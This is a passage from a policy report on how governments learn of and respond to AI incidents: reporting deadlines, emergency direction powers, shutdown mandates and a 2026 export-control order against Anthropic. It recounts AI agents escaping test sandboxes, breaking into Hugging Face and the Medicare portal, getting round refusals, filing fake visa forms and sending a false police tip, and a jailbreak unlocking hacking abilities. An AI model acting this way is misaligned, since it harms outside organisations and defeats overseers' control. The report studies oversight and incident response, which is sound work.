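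But criminal liability could discourage reporting. A prompt and honest report would help prosecutors if the company had been careless, so its lawyers might prefer to say as little as possible. The protections in recommendation 4 would reduce that problem. Piper Alderman notes that the government did not mention such protections when it announced the six duties, although a parliamentary committee had recommended them in October. HeadTopics reported that companies could expect some protection if they reported on time. Unless the bill settles whether companies will be protected, the offence could undermine the reporting duty.

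### Who reads the reports, and who writes them

The Forum's warning that a reporting duty does not create a capacity to respond applies to most of these laws. New York's reports will go to an office in a department that supervises banks and insurers. The European AI Office is mainly a regulator. California's Office of Emergency Services manages the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, so it knows how to run an emergency, but it has little experience with AI models. Ortega treats whether the agency would have the technical skills as outside the scope of the proposal, even though the proposal depends on them.

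Services Australia received OpenAI's notice through a public mailbox on 10 September and passed it to the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September, according to EconoTimes. A legal deadline for OpenAI would not have shortened those five days, because the notice had already reached the wrong desk. The review also recommended clearer rules on how agencies report and escalate incidents, which HeadTopics linked to this delay. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan's skilled investigators would come from, Information Age reported. One solution to the delay would be to send every report first to a crisis desk staffed all night, which could alert responders and pass a copy to the regulator. American nuclear operators already have an emergency line of this kind to their regulator.

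Incomplete reports are an easier problem because existing rules already mostly address them. Under the European code, a developer's first report can leave out the root cause. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. American nuclear operators must keep the regulator informed as an incident unfolds.

A company might still have to write too many reports. One incident could require reports to California within 15 days, New York within three and the EU within two to 15, each with its own definitions. An Australian requirement would add a fourth. According to the geomastery blog post *a harder target*, a Home Affairs review of Australia's cyber strategy conceded that compliance reporting takes scarce cyber staff away from incident response. Governments could reduce the burden by accepting a common form.

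Lawyers are a harder problem, because these laws give them more to decide. Someone has to judge whether an event triggers the duty to report, and when the company knew enough for the deadline to start running. A cautious lawyer may tell engineers not to write down a conclusion until they are sure, which could delay the report by days without breaking the rule. Ortega's proposal would move some of this argument to the months before release, when nobody is in danger. The size of the penalties also matters. If a late report could cost 3% of turnover and an early one carries some protection, lawyers should be the first to recommend reporting. They may recommend waiting if lateness costs at most $1 million and a report could start a much larger lawsuit.

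### Whether a company must help after it has reported

None of the four laws in the table clearly obliges a company to help the government contain an emergency once it has reported.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and can fine them for not following it. If a developer promised in its framework to keep an engineer on call for officials, the state could enforce that promise. But developers write their own frameworks and can revise them, so they can leave such a promise out.

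The 2022 federal law will require companies to update their reports and preserve relevant data, which would help investigators. It does not require them to accept CISA's help or to assist other victims.

The European Union comes closest to imposing these duties. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to "cooperate as necessary" with the Commission and national authorities when they use their powers under it. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer's first report on an incident also covers what it has done in response and what it recommends the authorities do, which could be very useful early in a crisis. But these powers belong to AI supervisors, so an interior ministry or electricity regulator running an emergency would probably have to work through them.

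Ortega's proposal has a similar gap, because the agency's legal right to documents and access begins once the immediate threat is over. In the grid example, the developer's help on the first day is voluntary. The Australian review's terms of reference covered cooperation during incidents, but none of the six duties the government announced requires help during one. The bill could still include such a duty.

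Such a duty could be fairly short. A developer would have to name a person whom officials can reach at any hour, keep the logs and the version of the model that failed, and answer technical questions within a set number of hours until the emergency ends. Cloud providers could have the same duty when an incident involves their machines. The duty would not have settled the midnight dispute over the pharmacies in the hypothetical payments emergency, because by then the Dublin provider was answering questions and waiting for someone with the authority to tell it what to switch off.

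## The case for government power to give orders

Supporters of direction powers think governments should have the authority to give binding orders before a crisis begins. A cloud provider that cuts off a paying customer at a government's request may be breaking its contract, and the customer may sue. Its lawyers will want to read the request, and its managers will want to know whether rival providers received the same one. These concerns are sensible, but resolving them can take hours while an AI system spreads or failed payments pile up. A binding order settles them and lets the company show the customer afterwards that it had to comply. Companies may also answer requests faster if they know an order could follow.

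The case for direction powers depends on officials knowing what to order. In the invented payments emergency, a minister in a hurry could have ordered the Dublin provider to suspend the invoicing firm's whole account, which would have cut off 900 pharmacies. It took two more hours of talks to find the narrower step that worked. Direction powers therefore need a quick source of technical advice, and few existing powers have one.

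### China's emergency system

China has the most complete system on paper. Its Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. During the response, the government in charge can restrict the use of equipment and premises, suspend business that might make the harm worse, and requisition property, which it must return or pay for. China has used the system for natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics, but officials could apply the same powers to a data centre.

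China added AI to its emergency planning in February 2025, when a new National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents with earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that the leadership is thinking about AI disasters as severe as natural ones, though the entry itself is only about watching for trouble.

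The detailed instructions are in a guide that TC260, the national cyber security standards committee, issued in September 2025. It sorts incidents into ten types, including data leaks and cyber attacks, and four levels of severity. The level depends on the importance of the affected service and its data, the amount of business lost and the harm to society. Companies that offer generative AI to the public should write a plan for each type and level, set up a response team, run drills and monitor their services with automatic alerts. When an incident occurs, they should assess it, activate the plan, investigate, repair the service and test it before restoring it. They should report incidents of level three and above immediately, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide*. Chinese standards normally number the worst level as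 one, so that would cover all but the mildest incidents.

China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, supplies much of the technical knowledge. It collects reports of network incidents, warns the public and helps to coordinate repairs. It and TC260 jointly published the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. If the government had to give an order about a failing model, it could therefore consult an experienced technical body, though CNCERT knows far more about networks than about why models fail.

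Much of this is voluntary, including the TC260 guide, the governance framework and the main security standard for generative AI, which is only "recommended". The binding rules, mostly from 2023, require developers to register their models and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Zhang and colleagues find that these rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. The researchers describe the mechanisms for preparing for a catastrophe as underdeveloped and cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Still, a developer that needs a regulator's approval to offer its next model will probably feel obliged to follow the regulator's guidance.

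In early 2026, Chinese companies and local governments rushed to install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. CNCERT warned that it could misunderstand its user and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators moved quickly to restrict its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. The scare was minor, and regulators did not need to use the Emergency Response Law.

### Who can give orders elsewhere

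Australia, Britain and the United States all have laws that let officials give orders to companies in an emergency, but these laws were not written with AI developers in mind. The Australian entries in the table are based on the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *Government Assistance* and the Department of Home Affairs' consultation paper *Proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026).

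| Power | Who may order what | Steps before the order | Protection for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: government assistance | The home affairs minister can authorise the department's secretary to demand information, direct an action or ask a government agency to step in | A serious incident affects critical infrastructure and no other regulatory system would work. Before an action, the minister consults the company and must find it unwilling or unable to respond. Stepping in also needs the agreement of the prime minister and defence minister | Civil immunity for obeying a direction |
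| Australia: section 32 directions | The home affairs minister can tell an owner or operator of critical infrastructure to do something or stop doing it | An adverse assessment from the domestic intelligence agency, good-faith negotiation, and no other regulatory system that would work | The company can ask a court to review the decision |
| Britain: Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if time is short, can make temporary regulations that ban activities or take property | A serious threat to human welfare, the environment or security, and an urgent need. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them | Depends on the regulations, which can take property with or without compensation |
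| United States: Defense Production Act | The president can make companies put government contracts first and can demand information | A finding that national defence needs it, which can include protecting critical infrastructure | No liability for damages caused by obeying |
| United States: Communications Act, section 706 | The president can close or take over facilities for wire communication | A proclamation of war or the threat of war | Fair compensation for the owner |

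The Australian assistance powers are the most useful of these for a fast AI emergency. The critical infrastructure law covers the data storage and processing sector, with a class for commercial services that hold or process data for governments or other critical infrastructure. The secretary could probably have made the Sydney provider name the invoicing firm at 6 pm, which would have removed the first delay in the invented emergency. It is less clear whether the powers reach an AI developer. A model handling a bank's data is arguably a processing service, but nobody has tested that argument.

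The government can step in itself only after a cyber security incident, which might exclude cases where an escaped AI agent rents its computers instead of breaking into them. The procedure also takes time. According to a diagram from the Department of Home Affairs, officials first try to work with the company voluntarily, then the secretary applies to the minister, and has to apply again if the authorised step doesn't end the incident.

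The law puts some checks on the minister. The inspector-general of intelligence and security oversees any intervention, the minister reports to parliament each year on how often the government has used the powers, and the secretary must report on each incident to a parliamentary committee. But Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm, notes that companies cannot challenge these decisions under the usual judicial review statute. Companies can still seek review in the Federal Court or the High Court by other routes, but a court case is a slow way to contest an order that takes effect the same day.

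Section 32 is slower still. The Department of Home Affairs wants to replace the adverse assessment with simpler intelligence advice and to require the minister only to consider other regulatory systems. It says the current test "invites legal and procedural argument about process rather than outcomes". In its example, a data storage and processing provider has a foreign contractor with links to another state. After long negotiations fail, the minister orders the provider to move the most sensitive system access back to Australia by a set date. That is a good use of the power, but it would do little in an overnight emergency involving an AI agent.

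Britain designated its data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gives them closer contact with officials and more help in an emergency but no duty to obey orders. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, regulates larger data centres and lets the secretary of state direct regulated companies to act when a security failure threatens the nation, if the direction is necessary and proportionate. It covers cloud providers but has no separate category for AI developers. The Civil Contingencies Act could cover AI developers, since it counts disruption to the supply of money or to communications as a threat to human welfare. But ministers did not use it even for COVID-19, so officials have no practice with it.

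The Defense Production Act is mainly for getting things made. A president could use it to make a cloud provider lend computers to a hospital network, but would find it harder to make a developer withdraw a model. The federal government has used it on AI to get information. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the Biden administration would use it to make developers share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the executive order behind that requirement in January 2025. Section 706 of the Communications Act dates from the age of the telegraph, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers the internet.

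### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

When the US government wanted two models withdrawn, it used export control law. At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to it cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not tell at short notice which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. It also asked Amazon's cloud business, which sold access to them, to do the same in every region.

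The two sides disagree about why this happened. In the government's account, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, reported a jailbreak that unlocked Fable's hacking abilities. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI lead, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had been used to find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both accounts and calls the facts murky.

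The department sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports and takes effect immediately. It had often used such letters for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), but had never used one to control access to a model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three of the department's own advisory opinions, under which remote use of software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it. Rozenshtein, however, thought the government's legal theory was at least plausible. A customer with staff in Canada sued the government to have the letter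 struck down.

Both models were off within hours of the order, but it was a poor fit for the problem. The worry was a way round one model's safeguards, and the order restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic had no means of checking. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. On 26 June the department exempted the foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only, along with a group of trusted American organisations that defend critical infrastructure. Until then the order had also taken the model away from people who could have used it to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

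The episode also shows why people worry that the government could abuse this power. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a decision the company was challenging in court. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. These facts do not prove a vendetta, because Sacks's account would justify singling out one company. But the government did not publish the letter when it sent it, so outsiders could not judge whether the order was justified.

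Australia's rules for an action direction would have caught some of these problems. The minister would have had to consult Anthropic, find it unwilling or unable to respond adequately, and be satisfied that the order was proportionate and technically feasible. Simply asking about feasibility would have revealed that a ban on foreigners meant a ban on everyone. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a clear, fair statutory process based on technical facts. It had an interest in saying so, having just lost its best products, but the June order did meet hardly any of those conditions.

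The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks those promises. Without passing a law, the government thus got one developer to accept a duty to report and cooperate.

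Washington has since given instructions without stating a legal basis. After Anthropic's test agents sent false visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force declared that notifying the government and repairing the harm was "not optional", but named no penalty, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Clayton said the task force had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and patch their systems, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). After what happened in June, companies will probably obey such instructions. But an informal instruction gives a company none of the protection in the table, so if Anthropic's engineers broke something while patching another organisation's system, Anthropic could be liable.

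### Shutdown mechanisms required by law

Some proposals would require developers to be able to comply before any order arrives. The best known is California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. Before training a very large model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed to be able to shut down the machines of customers training such models. Developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it selected models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were.

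The June episode suggests that developers can already switch off the models they host. A legal requirement would make more difference for agents running inside a company in training or tests. Such agents caused several of the 2026 incidents, and customers never see them. The law could also require a stop command that still works when agents have overloaded the system. The invoicing firm's command failed for that reason, although SB 1047 would not have covered such a small firm.

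A shutdown duty cannot do much about copies outside the developer's control, including any that a system has already made of itself on other machines. Legislators narrowed SB 1047 to copies the developer controls, because open-source developers objected that they could not recall a file once people had downloaded it. If officials or a regulator could trigger the shutdown switch directly, a hacker who broke into their system could turn off a service that hospitals rely on, so it seems safer to keep the switch with the developer's staff and send them the order. The EU's AI Act more modestly requires high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine and recruitment, to have a stop button or similar control for the people operating them.

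A mechanism that nobody has tested may not work, so the useful part of a mandate would probably be a required drill. Once a year, a developer could show an inspector that it can stop one agent product while the rest of the service keeps running, and then restore the product. It could also record how long each step took.

### Reaching companies and copies abroad

Only a few governments have leading AI developers on their own territory. The others can give orders to what is within their borders, such as a local office, a cloud region or the businesses that use the model. The June order made some foreign governments more aware of this. European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to have its own AI. An Australian hospital using Fable 5 would have lost access that Saturday morning, local time, because of an unpublished letter from the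 US government.

Governments also have some leverage through their markets. The EU requires most foreign suppliers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative inside the EU, so regulators have someone to contact. If a company ignores an order, a government can tell local cloud providers to stop hosting its model or internet companies to block it. This works better against a company that wants to keep its customers than against a runaway AI agent.

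Senior politicians can often reach a chief executive directly. Albanese raised the Medicare breach with OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Information Age. But the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Altman about a week before OpenAI formally told the government about the breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. Access to executives is therefore a poor substitute for a phone number that an Australian duty officer can call at night to reach an engineer. Formal legal requests between countries' courts or police often take months. In an emergency, the quickest official route is usually to ask the government of the country where the company is based, as Australia did with Ireland in the invented case. That government then needs its own power to give the company orders, or has to persuade it to act.

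The United States and China are the hardest pair, because each has leading developers and neither would take orders from the other. In September 2026 the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel could be most useful for explaining an incident. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might reasonably suspect American spies, and a prompt message with the agent's records could stop it from retaliating. The message would be more convincing if Chinese specialists could check some of the records, which an American developer might be reluctant to release.

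Such a channel also works only if someone answers. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Regular test calls between technical staff, who have less to lose by answering, might make a refusal less likely. Even if someone answered, the call would not stop a downloaded Chinese model that was misbehaving on computers in Ohio. Its developer in Hangzhou could explain the model's known weaknesses, but the order to switch it off would have to go to whoever runs the computers.

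## Do companies warn governments in time?

Officials cannot order a company to stop an AI agent, or ask the company for help, until they know about the problem. Every way of bringing companies into an emergency therefore depends on an early warning. The incidents of 2026 are the first substantial evidence of how early that warning comes. In the best documented ones, an agent running in a test or on an internal task did something nobody had asked for that affected an outside organisation. The harm was small each time, so the cases are weak evidence of how companies would behave in a disaster. They do show how companies behaved when they could mostly decide whom to tell and when.

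### The Medicare breach, day by day

The breach of the Australian Medicare portal has the fullest public record, because Senator Fatima Payman asked the government for its correspondence. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) has a timeline based on them.

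OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Between about 4 and 5 am on Friday 19 June (still 18 June in the United States, the date many reports give), it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data. The service held totals, such as spending on drug subsidies. The government said the agent had not reached any personal information, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

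OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find out about the Medicare case. After its agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, OpenAI started searching billions of old test and training runs for similar behaviour. Its security team had a record of the Medicare case by Wednesday 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government for another four weeks.

At 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, OpenAI sent Services Australia a five-paragraph email, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It went to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and Gallagher later said it attracted hoaxes, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reported. The cyber security team found the email at 2.12 pm on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

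The team began checking the claim on Monday 14 September. On Tuesday it confirmed the flaw, with help from staff who test the agency's systems by attacking them, and Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate. Gallagher heard about it that week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and the AI Safety Institute did not know until 19 September, nine days after the email.

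In the email, OpenAI had offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, Bot Mutiny reported. Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI briefed them that day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

### Where the 92 days went

The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. The table divides that time into three parts and estimates how long each would have lasted under a 24-hour, a 72-hour and a 15-day reporting deadline, counted from the day the company discovers an incident. The estimates assume the law covered the event, though California's probably would not have. They also assume OpenAI reported right at the deadline and the government then took as long as it actually did.

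| Part of the delay | Actual | 24-hour deadline | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not know (19 June to 12 August) | 54 days | 54 days | 54 days | 54 days |
| OpenAI knew but had not reported (12 August to 10 September) | 29 days | 1 day | 3 days | 15 days |
| The news was moving through government (10 to 19 September) | 9 days | 9 days | 9 days | 9 days |
| Total | 92 days | 64 days | 66 days | 78 days |

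Even the strictest deadline would have cut the delay by less than a third. Under it, Albanese's office would have heard on 22 August, about nine weeks after the breach.

No reporting law would have shortened the 54 days, because a company cannot report what it has not found. A deadline that runs from discovery might make this stage longer, since a company that rarely checks its logs would rarely trigger the deadline. Shortening it would require a different duty, such as reviewing agents' actions within a week of each run or monitoring them live. That could be expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review in the autumn, using about 7,000 specialised chips to process 50 petabytes of records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A small developer could not afford a review on that scale, though it would also have far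 fewer records to check.

The boundary between the 54-day and 29-day periods is slightly uncertain. The tabled documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so someone may have noticed it a few days earlier.

Reporting laws are meant to address delays like OpenAI's 29 days. The company said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

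The OpenAI case tests the Frontier Model Forum's warning that short deadlines produce poor reports. OpenAI had four weeks, longer than any deadline in the table, and still sent a five-paragraph email that officials could not fully understand without a briefing. Some facts were still changing after that. Albanese first mentioned three other government websites that OpenAI's agents might have used, and by the October hearing the company had confirmed access to data in at least five, including the Medicare portal. Waiting for a complete account could therefore delay a report by months.

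Meanwhile the flaw in the portal stayed open. Anyone who found it could have run commands on the server without an account or a password, and Services Australia only started strengthening the system after it had read the email. On 26 August, two weeks after it recorded the Medicare case, OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face breach and called it a "warning shot". On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, with six cases that did not include Medicare. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the framework puts cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track", for security reasons. Delaying public reports is sensible, because describing an unrepaired flaw would help thieves, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the owner of the flawed system.

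The nine-day delay inside government depended largely on who read the email first. OpenAI's choice of inbox was poor but not absurd, because researchers typically use it to report security flaws, as Information Age noted. Services Australia has a round-the-clock cyber security centre, whose analysts stayed up on Monday night to investigate the flaw. If the email had reached them on Thursday, they might have started four days earlier. Better handling by the agency would not have fixed everything, because the AI Safety Institute did not hear until four days after Tuesday's confirmation. Its staff were probably the officials best placed to know what to ask OpenAI.

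### Hugging Face: the victim spoke first

The breach that led OpenAI to search its records became public much faster. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for answers to the test they had been set. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, a week after the first of those actions. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agent was responsible, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

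The attackers were easier to notice at Hugging Face, where their activity lasted about two and a half days and, California alleges, involved some 700 agents. The Medicare agent seems to have needed about an hour, before dawn, on an old system. Victims will probably raise the alarm when incidents are easy to notice, as most emergencies are, while warnings about less visible ones will depend on the developer.

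For crisis coordination, the five days from 16 to 21 July matter most, because the public knew that somebody had broken into Hugging Face but OpenAI had not yet said publicly that its agents had done it. OpenAI may have told Hugging Face privately. But if the victim had been a hospital network and the developer had stayed silent for five days, the police would have spent that time looking for a human hacker. During a live attack, the most valuable information a developer can give is that the attacking system is its own, and it can say this before it knows anything about the cause.

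IBTimes UK, the Associated Press and CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) mention no notice to any government in July in their coverage of the breach. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested its models without proper safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had found.

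### Anthropic's searches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic checked 141,006 runs and found three in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic published the result on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search had missed a batch of records. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

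Anthropic then looked for less serious behaviour. In late September it found that its test models had filed 20 applications for American visas on the State Department's real website. All were incomplete, so the department processed none, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Anthropic told officials on 8 October and the White House the following day. The company wrote in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it had notified every government agency involved. It left the agencies' names out of the public report, partly at the request of the organisations affected.

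News reports disagree about when the models filed the applications. A State Department official dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, relying on other press reports, put one in May 2026 and 19 in August 2026. Depending on which dates are right, Anthropic took either more than a year or less than two months to notice most of the forms. The official's dates seem more likely to be right, since the department received the forms.

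The same review found the invented murder tip to the Philadelphia police, and the dates for that case are firmer. The model sent the tip on 18 July, but a spam filter stopped it before any detective read it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

| Case | Who found it | Time undetected | Time from discovery to notice | Whom the company told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
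| Medicare portal | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | 54 days | 29 days | Services Australia, through a public inbox |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face had found the intrusion by 16 July | A week at most | Unclear; OpenAI's public announcement came five days after the victim's | The public; press accounts mention no notice to a government at the time |
| Visa applications | Anthropic, reviewing old runs | More than a year, or under two months, for most of them | Roughly one to two and a half weeks | The State Department, then the White House |
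| Philadelphia tip | Anthropic, reviewing old runs | 72 days | 9 days | The police |

Anthropic held the Philadelphia tip for nine days, which would have broken a 24-hour or 72-hour rule but met a 15-day one. It was about three times as fast as OpenAI had been over Medicare. But on 24 September, four days before Anthropic found the tip, Albanese had publicly rebuked OpenAI for its slowness, so Anthropic knew that it could be criticised for delay. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic was faster because it was a better company or because it had been warned. Nine days is still long for a false form, because there was no complicated break-in to reconstruct. The visa case prompted the Super Intelligence Force's warning about delay.

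The cases also show that detection after the fact is a weak safeguard. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and other outlets reported that Anthropic has since cut live web access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. That reduces incidents in tests, but not among agents that customers run on the open internet, where web access is often the product's main purpose.

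### What a useful notice needs

The Medicare email failed partly because of where it went. Kwon told the committee that companies should use "all the right channels", so that several parts of government know. A company needs to contact at least the owner of the affected system, who can repair it, and a central desk that can see whether the same thing is happening elsewhere. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If each gets a separate email, it may reasonably conclude that it has a small local problem, and no government learns that one developer's agents have been getting into systems all over the world.

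Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman in early September. Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach, and Altman may not have known about it.

The wording of OpenAI's email mattered too. Its heading called the problem a "security vulnerability", and the company wrote that its model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions, as an outside researcher would when reporting a bug. The email also listed what the model had read and written on the server, but OpenAI did not rate how serious the event was in the passages that Information Age quotes. Services Australia's staff reacted as they would to a bug report. They spent their first two working days establishing whether the flaw existed, and their security chief told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". The agency did not ask OpenAI for details of what its agent had done until a week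 later.

A severity rating would help only if it measured more than damage. Marles called the impact of the Medicare breach relatively minor, so a rating based on harm alone would have given the email low priority. The breach was important because an agent had met repeated refusals and found a way round them without anyone telling it to. The notice should therefore rate the agent's behaviour separately from the damage and state whether the agent is still running.

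A notice of this kind could be very short. On 13 August, someone at OpenAI could have phoned the Australian Signals Directorate to say that one of the company's agents had broken into the Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, by a route that was still open. The caller could have added that the agent had stopped, that there was no sign so far of access to patient records, and that an engineer was available to explain the details. OpenAI probably had almost all of this in its internal record by then, and the directorate could have had the portal closed that week.

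Somebody also has to be on duty to act on a warning, including at the company. On 20 September, according to California's complaint, another OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, a large improvement on 54 days, but no automatic control stopped the run, which continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in. The delay did little damage, but an agent that was copying itself or moving money could do a great deal in the same time. Even if OpenAI had alerted a government instantly, the government would have had to wait two hours for the company to stop the run.

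### The incidents nobody has reported

These cases all came to light because a company searched its own records and published the results, or because a victim noticed. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. The inquiry had to ask why the government's own security agencies had missed it. Any table of delays leaves out incidents that neither side has found, or that a company has found and kept quiet about.

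This makes the known delays look shorter than the true ones. An incident from June 2026 that a developer finds in 2028 will have a delay of two years, but it is missing from today's figures. Anthropic's January break-in shows how easily incidents are missed, since the company overlooked a whole batch of records even while actively searching. The lists of incidents also depend on who searches hardest. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. There may have been none, or its search may not have reached them. A developer that has disclosed no incidents may have safer agents than OpenAI, or it may keep worse records.

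California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a company can know of more incidents than it publishes. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 cases by the time of the lawsuit. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explained that the larger figure comes from the company's own reports and does not represent confirmed attacks. Many of the incidents may have affected nobody outside OpenAI, and it may have told the relevant organisations privately about others. Still, outsiders learned the larger number only because a state with legal powers had asked.

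Outside researchers could help estimate how many incidents companies don't report to governments. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, Transluce, an independent AI research lab, recorded a crude and unsuccessful attempt to attack the US Department of Education's website by agents that presumably had links to OpenAI. Suppose researchers and victims, working without the companies' help, identified 20 such incidents from website logs, and the developers had already told a government about 15 of them. That would suggest that governments hear about roughly three-quarters of the incidents that outsiders can detect. The estimate would be too optimistic for quiet incidents like the Medicare breach, which outsiders tend to miss as well. It would also leave out incidents that never leave a company's own network, which only people who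 work for the company could report.

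## What law and secrecy allow each side to share

A company that wants to report an incident early will usually ask its lawyers first. They will want to know whether a prosecutor could quote the report in court, whether a journalist could obtain it, and whether sending it would break a promise to a customer. The officials who receive the report have their own rules, which may stop them from telling the company why it matters. Governments can relax many of these rules, but they mostly have to do so before an emergency starts.

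### What a company risks by telling the government

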